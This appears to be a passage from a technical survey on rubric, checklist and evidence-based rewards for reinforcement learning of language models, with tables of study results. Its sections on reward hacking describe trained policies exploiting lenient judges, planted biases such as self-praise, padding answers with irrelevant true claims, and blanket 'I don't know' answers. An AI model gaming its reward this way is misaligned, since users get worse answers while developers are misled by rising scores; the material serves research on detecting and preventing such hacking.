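Letting the model that wrote the rubrics see the reference answer raised scores by about 4 points, and human-written rubrics did no better. Rubrics written without the reference were barely better than showing the reference to the judge. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded HealthBench, so part of the gain there may reflect its preferences. Those preferences are less likely to explain the relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

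Criteria can also come from failures. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), four small Qwen models answered each instruction, and Qwen2.5-72B then listed the ways such answers could fail and weighted each item by importance. When the researchers compared checklists for 50 instructions by hand, they preferred these 56% of the time, against 38% for checklists extracted from the instruction alone.

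They used the checklists to choose preference pairs for DPO. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training on the same judge's scores without a checklist lowered it to 76.1%. Checklist training was the only method they tried that improved results on all five benchmarks, although one specialised reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality.

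### Which criteria are worth keeping

If every answer in a GRPO group satisfies a criterion, the criterion adds the same amount to every reward and cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits broad criteria until they distinguish between answers. Its method, recursive rubric decomposition, starts with eight sample answers and splits any criterion that more than two of them satisfy. It discards criteria that duplicate others or favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and it stops after 15 rejected proposals. The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20.

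On JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with one written from the question alone, which is worse than chance. Rubrics written from both the question and sample answers raised its accuracy to 66.8%, and the full method raised it to 73.3%.

Splitting a criterion can give one aspect of the answer too much influence, because several of the new criteria may measure nearly the same thing. Shen and colleagues correct for this by setting the weights to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the verdicts and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If two criteria have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, each gets about 0.73 times the weight it would get if they were uncorrelated.

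In training, the policy's reward rose by up to 160% with these rubrics, compared with 10 to 20% for earlier ones. These figures are weak evidence by themselves because each policy was scored with the rubric it trained on. The gains on separate benchmarks, including the hard part of HealthBench, are better evidence. A weakness of the filter is that it assumes the stronger model's answers are better on every point that matters.

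A rubric criterion can distinguish between answers and still be unnecessary. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question whose correct answer is "Canberra". The rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style, so a wrong answer in the right style scores 2/3 and a correct answer in the wrong style scores 1/3. To test whether a criterion is necessary, they generate a strong answer that violates it, then edit the answer to comply. If the edit doesn't improve the answer, they drop the criterion.

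Reading a rubric is a poor substitute for examining answers written to satisfy it. When one version of a HealthBench rubric contained a planted harmful criterion, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better version 40% of the time from the text alone, but 91% of the time when it compared answers written for each version.

### From verdicts to one number

Some criteria describe mistakes and carry negative weights. With verdicts $c_k$ and weights $w_k$ as before, the reward becomes

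$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}.$$

The points are added up and divided by the sum of the positive weights only, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and makes none of the listed mistakes scores 1. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to introduce reinforcement learning. An answer earns 3 points for being well structured and step-by-step, earns 6 for explaining the agent, environment and reward, and loses 7 for confusing the roles of environment and reward. An answer that does all three scores (3 + 6 − 7)/9, or 0.22, and one that only makes the mistake scores −0.78.

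Gunjal and colleagues instead worded mistakes positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation". In the example above, an empty answer would earn 7/16, or 0.44, for avoiding the confusion. This wording makes no difference under GRPO, whose normalisation cancels the change from $r$ to $(9r+7)/16$. It does matter when developers use absolute thresholds, for example to drop tasks whose average score is too high.

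Judges can also rate each criterion from 0 to 10. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that ratings gave better policies than yes-or-no verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight with the stronger judge. That judge's ratings were less accurate than its yes-or-no verdicts, but they produced fewer ties, so GRPO had more differences to learn from. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the best average score in 12 of 16 settings. Most differences between ratings and yes-or-no verdicts were below 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Other language models supplied both the final grades and the accuracy labels.

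The judge can also combine the criteria into a single score itself. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This avoids setting weights by hand, but a developer can no longer see which criteria determined the score.

### Does judging the parts reduce error?

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) compared judging whole answers with judging one constraint at a time, using instructions whose constraints a program can check, such as a word limit. It used the programs to measure the judge's errors, not to supply the reward. GPT-OSS-20B's Youden's index was only 0.14 when it judged whether a whole answer met every constraint, but 0.59 when it judged each constraint separately. Part of the difference arose because the judge also considered content that the programs did not check when it judged whole answers.

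Averaging can reduce the remaining noise. If the judge's errors on $K$ criteria are independent, the variance of the average verdict is at most $1/(4K)$, or about 0.04 for six criteria, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict. Averaging helps less when the errors are correlated, and it does not correct a judge that is lenient on every criterion.

The training results partly matched these measurements. Decomposition helped with the weaker judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but not with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The policy, Cohere's Command R7B, started at 73.9% on IFEval, a test of program-checkable instructions. With the 20B judge, it reached 84.2% when the reward was the share of checklist items satisfied and 80.8% when the reward was a verdict on the whole answer. With the 120B judge, it reached 85.0% with the checklist and 85.6% with the whole-answer verdict.

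The quality of the checklist mattered more than the judge's errors. After 200 steps with the 20B judge, checklists from the untrained policy gave 75.1%, checklists from DeepSeek-R1 gave 82.4%, and the true list of constraints gave 85.9%. Replacing the judge with exact programs added only another 1.3 points.

### Programs for some parts and a judge for the rest

When a program can check a criterion exactly, adding a judge's score only adds error. The checklist method generates a program for such items but averages the program's result with the judge's score. If the program gives 0 because a required word is missing and the judge gives 90 out of 100, the item still scores 45.

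Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, separate the two. Code checks length, format and keywords, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judges everything else, such as style. Each part gets 1 only if the answer meets all its constraints, and the reward is the average of the two. They trained a version of Tülu 3, an open model, and removed parts of the reward in turn:

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
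|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4% | 63% |
| Code for its constraints, judge for the rest | 84.5% | 72% |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7% | 70% |
| Judge for its constraints only | 76.2% | 73% |
| Code for its constraints only | 74.7% | 59% |

Training on the code checks alone made the policy worse on CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints. About 78% of the constraints in the training data needed a judge, so the code checks didn't cover them. Rewards rose fastest when the judge checked everything, but that policy did worse on both tests than the one trained on the combined reward. Peng and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been easier to exploit.

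Sometimes programs can check the reasoning too. In Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, the policy predicts the best move in a chess position. It first learns from 10,000 examples to write its analysis in a fixed format, which lets a simple parser extract claims such as "Black's win rate is about 87%". A chess engine or the rules of the game then check each claim, without a model judge. The total reward is

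$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where the terms cover the format, the chosen move and the individual claims. The weight $w_k$ rises when the policy does poorly on claims of type $k$, which directs training towards its weak points. It could also direct training towards a faulty check that no answer can satisfy.

Rewarding only the format and the move raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 21.2% to 53.4%, but its average error in estimating win rates grew from 0.31 to 0.45. Rewarding the claims as well lowered the error to 0.22 without reducing accuracy, which was 53.6%. The improvement in the claims is unsurprising, since training rewarded them directly. The method needs a domain with a trusted source for every claim, which medical advice and essays lack. For factual claims, a judge can search for evidence instead.

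Developers can also use different kinds of reward for different tasks. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes Omni-Thinker, which combines rule-based rewards with rubric-based preferences for dialogue and writing. It also describes Kimi K2, a large open model whose developers used explicit criteria, including some for tool use, to generate data and train the model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a study in which rewards computed by a program for closed problems and rubric rewards for open ones worked better together than either did alone.

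### Adding the parts or making some a condition

Suppose answer A passes one of two program checks and all three judged criteria, while answer B passes both program checks and one judged criterion. Which answer training favours depends entirely on how the reward combines the parts:

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all five criteria | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Judged share, but only if both program checks pass | 0 | 0.33 |
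| VerIF's average of two all-or-nothing scores | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product of the same two scores | 0 | 0 |

Adding the scores lets good style make up for a failed check. This is reasonable if the check is for a preferred length, but not if it is for a safe dose. The bicarbonate response that recommended five times the reference dose earned 0.45 from a weighted sum. If the score had been conditional on the dose, it would have been zero.

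Requiring an answer to pass every check also makes rewards rarer. If a policy passes each of two checks 30% of the time, independently, 9% of its answers pass both, and about 22% of groups of 16 answers contain none that do. With five such checks, 96% of groups contain no passing answer, so the policy learns nothing from them. The requirement also means that a single faulty checker can block the reward for a correct answer, for example by rejecting it over an extra space.

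Dash and colleagues use a reward between these extremes. An answer that satisfies every item on the checklist receives 1, and any other answer receives $\beta s$, where $s$ is the share of items it satisfies and $\beta$ scales the partial credit. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that satisfies four of five items receives 0.4. This is more than it would receive for satisfying fewer items, but satisfying the fifth would raise the reward to 1.

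Peng and colleagues mention multiplication as an alternative but used the average in their experiments, so their results don't show which rule trains better. A sensible default is to make a check a condition only when failing it makes an answer useless or dangerous, the check is reliable, and the policy already passes it fairly often.

### Training the judge on cases with known answers

Known answers can improve the judge as well as the reward. Yang and colleagues' survey describes a method called Self-Principled Critique Tuning. The model writes principles and critiques for each task, and reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards trains its judgements.

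Dash and colleagues tried a harder case, where the policy and the judge share weights, so each update can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. In the plain version, IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps as the judge drifted towards accepting everything.

To prevent this, they also trained the model to judge examples with known labels, and later added recent answers on which its repeated verdicts largely agreed. They penalised "yes" verdicts on answers that had failed the checklist as a whole. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a modest gain compared with the results from a separate judge. A program could check all the constraints, so the experiment does not show whether labelled examples would also improve a judge's verdicts on how clear an explanation is.

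### What decomposition loses

An answer can satisfy every criterion and still be bad. A response to the bicarbonate question might recommend 150 mEq in one paragraph and 780 mEq in another. It would satisfy a criterion that requires a recommendation of about 150 mEq, but a doctor couldn't safely follow it. Judging each criterion separately can miss such contradictions, poor organisation and other problems with how the parts fit together.

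Criteria can also omit a requirement that a reader would take for granted. In early runs of the checklist method, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added to every checklist a criterion that the response must address the request directly and suit its context.

A general criterion like this brings back part of the whole-answer judgement that the checklist was meant to replace, including its errors, but that judgement is sometimes useful. Dash and colleagues describe a request for two science fiction books that ends with a set phrase. An answer listing *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the checks on the number of items and the closing phrase, but a judge of the whole answer might object that these books are closer to political fiction. Neither verdict is clearly wrong, but only the second depends on whether the books fit the request.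 Training on the checks alone would not reward the policy for choosing better books, and the policy could learn to exploit that omission.

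## How do models exploit rubrics, and does a better judge prevent it?

A policy can raise its rubric score without improving its answers if the judge credits criteria that the answers don't meet. It can also do so if no criterion covers a fault in them, such as a false claim. A more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes about the criteria, but it can't deduct points for a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

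Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, one run used a weak judge and the other a strong one, with all other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were never part of the reward.

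### How often the judges were wrong

To choose the judges, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts per domain. These are shares of all verdicts on individual criteria:

| Judge | Medical: wrongly credited | Medical: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
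| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o-mini served as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. GPT-4o-mini erred on 10.3% of verdicts. By the panel's count, the untrained policy met only about a quarter of the medical criteria. Based on that rough figure, GPT-4o-mini accepted one in seven unmet criteria, and about a third of the credits it gave before training were wrong.

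### The exploitation rate

To see what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the policy had just started to satisfy. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts per domain and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,U}{\sum w\,N}.$$

Each criterion has a weight $w$. $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $U$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. Suppose the judge newly credits an answer to the bicarbonate question with three criteria, weighted 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7, and all three panel models reject one of the two essential criteria (weight 1.0). The rate is then 1.0/2.7, or 37%.

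Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge just as much. Their rate on medical prompts also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

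The 65% rate covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the reward was undeserved. It can rise just because the policy runs out of real improvements while the judge keeps making mistakes. The policy improved under the weak judge at first. The panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising.

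Scores on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, graded by GPT-4.1, showed the same pattern. The policy trained against the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at the end.

### Three mistakes that judges repeat

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge went wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric from the same collection that can illustrate these types. The rubric is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation of the elbow.

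In 36.0% of cases, the judge counted a requirement as met when the response satisfied only part of it. For example, one criterion asks for a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors that link bone growth to the risk. A judge makes this mistake if it credits a list of three factors that doesn't explain the link.

In another 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied. For example, the rubric requires a statement that the injury is very rare after age 7, but the judge might credit an answer that says only that it is most common between ages 1 and 4.

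The remaining 29.4% were imprecise matches, where the judge accepted a related idea or an answer that was only on the right topic. For example, if the rubric requires a peak between 2 and 3 years, "toddlers are most at risk" is on topic but doesn't give the age range.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy produced more of the answers that judges already misgraded and didn't need to find a new exploit.

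### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions, and measured how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric. The average difference is

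$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\right],$$

where $x$ is the question, $C$ the rubric, $y$ an answer written with the rubric in view, and $\ell$ the average log-probability per token. They call this the *self-internalization gap*. It is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write unaided what it would write with the rubric in front of it.

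Within each of the four runs, this gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward did not indicate a reason to stop. Across three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score (out of 100). Stopping at the highest training reward would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points, so using the gap helped, but only slightly.

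The signal works because the policy writes much better answers when it can see the rubric. On medical prompts, the panel scored these answers 0.75 even before training, about twice the best score the policy ever reached without the rubric. But these answers follow the rubric, including its omissions, so the gap can't reveal a missing criterion.

### Faults that the rubric doesn't mention

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the same three panel models to compare the strong-judge medical policy with the untrained model. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged the answers without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The average ratings without a rubric, from 1 to 7, show why:

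| Quality | Untrained | Trained with strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for including wanted content but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for avoiding faults. The answers nearly tripled in length. The number of false claims rose as answers satisfied more of the content criteria, but the proportion of claims that were false barely correlated with those criteria. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because its answers contained more claims. These are correlations,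 and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the weights would have prevented the decline.

Using the strong judge instead of the weak one still reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

The instructions for judging without a rubric may have increased the preference for the untrained model. Under them, conciseness was one of five qualities to judge, and a long list with several errors was supposed to score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The preference was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the untrained model won about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner under both methods. HealthBench rubrics give penalties more weight, about 22%, but the policy didn't train on them, so the weaker preference doesn't show that more penalties would have fixed the problem.

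*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding and fixing gaps in a rubric before training. In the paper's example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places it in Asia. One model writes flawed answers that satisfy the whole rubric, another confirms that the flaw is serious, and a third revises the rubric until the flawed answer loses marks. After up to seven rounds, the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question. Policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. However, models both find the gaps and approve the repairs, so a gap that they all overlook stays in the rubric.

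Physicians edited draft medical rubrics for *ClinAlign* (2026), which attributes the resulting advantage in training to clearer and better-specified criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also aims to fix the design of medical rubrics rather than the judge.

### Planting a bias to watch the policy find it

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases instead. Their reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, a warm closing phrase or praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on eight combinations of bias and dataset, and it learned to exploit six:

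| Training data | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score | Score without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
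| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in poor ones. Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers, because training reinforced both together. Self-praise took longest to emerge but did the most damage. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, rare triggers that accompanied wrong answers tended to die out, but the late onset of self-praise here is a reason not to assume that a bias is harmless because it is rare early in training.

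Wang and colleagues also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training logs without seeing the planted bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is and then searches for the step where it began. In five of the six runs, its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference. Simpler monitors that examined sampled steps one at a time missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison does not measure how often either method raises false alarms.

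### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

*Rubric Dropout*, also from Scale AI, tries to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit. At each training step, Yang, Guo and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. They scored all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares the answers with one another.

The method leaves the average signal pointing the same way but makes it noisier. If $u$ is an answer's advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and each criterion is dropped independently with probability $f$, then

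$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{drop}}]=(1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{Var}[u_{\text{drop}}]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average. Take one answer that is 0.8 ahead on a single criterion and another that is 0.2 ahead on each of four, all with a weight of 1. Both have $u=0.8$, but at $f=0.5$ the variance is 0.16 for the first answer and 0.04 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a less dependable reward than a broad improvement. The paper offers this as intuition and does not claim to have established it as the mechanism.

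The experiments trained Qwen3 models against GPT-4o-mini and tested them on new prompts and rubrics, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger outside judge. These are its scores for the 8B model:

| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
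| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a much better policy than continuing with dropout, but the developer would have needed a way to recognise the peak. On the medical data, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

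Criteria dropout works less well when a rubric contains near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and it added another 0.8 to 2.8 points to the outside judge's score. Nearly all these comparisons used one training run per setting. No form of dropout can penalise a fault that the full rubric omits.

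### The outside judges are models too

All three studies measure reward hacking with other language models, which may share the training judge's mistakes or make different ones. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the outside judge would shift its scores by a constant, so it couldn't make them fall while the training judge's scores rose. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out errors that change as the policy changes. The answers themselves give some evidence of reward hacking, because late in the ordinary science run every answer hit the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and empty list items.

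Wang and colleagues avoid part of the problem because they know which bias they planted. Five of the authors labelled 120 answers without knowing which stage of training they came from, and all five agreed on 85 of them. This confirms that people can see the shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the answers had become worse. On one general benchmark, Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy from the instruction data scored higher than the one trained without a planted bias (10.5 against 8.5).

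Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain. They used macro-F1, which averages accuracy scores for "pass" and "fail" verdicts and equals 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, while two groups of physicians in *ClinConsensus* (2026) averaged about 77 against each other on a different set of medical rubrics. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports a larger check, over 60,896 examples, in which GPT-4.1, the HealthBench grader, matched or exceeded average physician agreement in five of seven themes.

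The weak judge also looks less bad when measured against the expert labels. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, about four to six points below the strong judge, although it had disagreed with the panel two to three times as often. Some of the strong judge's closer agreement with the panel may come from mistakes they share. In *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter training judge matched a doctor's labels less well than GPT-4.1 did, but the gain from training remained when other models re-scored the answers.

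In Mahmoud and colleagues' check, experts labelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from a policy trained against a judge, so the panel's accuracy on the exploited answers is uncertain. The experts also judged individual criteria rather than choosing between whole answers, so only the preferences of three language models support the finding that the untrained model wrote better answers than the strong-judge policy.

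## What does a judge gain by searching for evidence?

As the medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study grew longer, they contained more false claims, and the rubrics gave the judge few ways to penalise those claims. A judge that relies on its memory may miss them, but searching for evidence lets it compare them with documents that neither it nor the policy wrote.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with an ordinary judge that rated answers from 0 to 10, and the share of unsupported claims in the model's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. When they instead used a judge that read web pages and rejected any answer that contradicted them, the share fell to 37.5%. The difference comes partly from the evidence and partly from how the judge's findings became a reward.

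### From an answer to a set of labels

Suppose a policy writes this about nursemaid's elbow: "Good question! It is most common between ages 1 and 4. Doctors usually treat it with surgery, and a 2011 survey in Leeds found more cases among twins." A typical evidence check has five steps:

1. Extract the claims. "Good question!" contains nothing to check, which leaves three.
2. Make each claim stand alone. "It" becomes "nursemaid's elbow", because a search for the original wording could return pages about any childhood complaint.
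3. Retrieve passages for each claim, from the web or from a fixed collection.
4. Label each claim. The passages support the age range. They contradict the claim about surgery, since doctors normally move the bone back by hand. They don't mention the Leeds survey.
5. Combine the labels. The passages support one claim in three, for a reward of 0.33. If the reward is instead the share of claims that nothing contradicts, it is 0.67.

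Min and colleagues introduced this kind of scoring in 2023 with FActScore, which splits biographies into single facts and reports the share that a source supports. SAFE (2024) extended it to other subjects and added steps to rewrite vague references and remove irrelevant claims. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that a source could confirm or refute, and uses the neighbouring sentences to clarify those claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection from the VeriScore paper that SAFE's relevance step also removed many checkable claims. VeriScore credits any supported claim, even an irrelevant one, which becomes a problem when a policy trains on the score.

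How a text is split into claims affects the final verdicts. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, had the same 8-billion-parameter model split texts in different ways. With FActScore's instructions, it produced 22.9 claims per text, and the verdicts had a macro-F1 of 65.5. With VeriScore's instructions, it produced 8.3 claims and the macro-F1 was 69.8. After they trained the model to split texts, it produced 8.1 claims and the macro-F1 rose to 71.8. The trained model identifies relations such as cause and negation before it splits a sentence. Without that step, "she resigned because of the scandal" could become "she resigned" and "there was a scandal", and a judge could confirm both without checking whether the scandal was the reason she resigned.

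When a text passes only if every claim in it passes, a true text with more claims is also more likely to be wrongly rejected. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, independently of one another, a completely true text passes 78% of the time with eight claims and 50% of the time with 23.

Checkers make many mistakes even when given the right evidence. *DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to break a claim into questions, answer them from a supplied document and give a verdict. Part of the reward multiplies three scores for each question, so a well-phrased question can't make up for an invented answer. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and on false claims, was 86.3% on benchmarks like its training data and 69.8% on others. Youden's index is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so these figures correspond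 to 0.73 and 0.40. An index of 0.40 is a weak signal for training, and having to search for the document would add more errors.

### How true claims can make up for false ones

The simplest graded reward is $S/T$, where $T$ is the number of claims in an answer and $S$ is the number that the evidence supports. FactGRPO, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues examined, uses $S/(1+T)$ as its main term, which avoids division by zero when an answer makes no claims. Chen and colleagues' *binary retrieval-augmented reward* gives 0 if the evidence contradicts anything in the answer and 1 otherwise.

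Suppose an answer about nursemaid's elbow makes six claims, of which the evidence supports four and contradicts two. The policy could add ten true statements that nobody asked for, such as "the elbow joins the upper arm to the forearm". It could also delete the two false claims, or decline to answer:

| Answer | Supported claims | $S/T$ | $S/(1+T)$ | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0 |
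| Ten irrelevant truths added | 14 of 16 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Two false claims deleted | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | none made | – | 0 | 1 |

Both graded rewards rise when the policy pads the answer, although its two false claims remain. $S/(1+T)$ ranks the padded answer above the corrected one. The all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for padding a false answer, but it doesn't penalise padding in a true one.

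The all-or-nothing reward has the opposite weakness, because each additional claim is another chance to fail. If every claim has a 5% chance of contradicting the evidence, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21% of the time. A policy can therefore get more reward by making fewer claims, and if this were the only reward, it could get full reward by answering "I don't know" to every question.

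### Training on all or nothing

Chen and colleagues took their training prompts from real conversations between people and OpenAI's models. For each prompt, they searched Google using the reply from the original conversation and saved up to ten pages, discarding prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picked eight passages from the saved pages to match the prompt and the policy's answer. Qwen3-32B then checked the whole answer against those passages for contradictions in one pass, which avoids the splitting step and needs less compute.

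The judge accepts any claim that the retrieved passages don't mention. This is lenient, but it limits the harm from a bad search. If the passages are all irrelevant, every answer gets a reward of 1 and the policy learns nothing from that question. A reward given only for supported claims would penalise true answers when the search failed.

They compared this reward with four alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate the most factual of eight answers it had written. DPO used pairs of its answers with a large difference in factuality but similar lengths. The other two were reinforcement learning with an ordinary judge and with VeriScore. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

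| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

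On long answers, the two evidence-based rewards reduced unsupported claims by similar amounts but differed more in their side effects. The policy trained on VeriScore lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval, the test of general chat quality, while the all-or-nothing policy lost 0.8. The VeriScore policy also tended to write vaguer, more superficial text. The gap in AlpacaEval scores was smaller with Qwen3-4B, where the VeriScore policy lost only 3.3 points.

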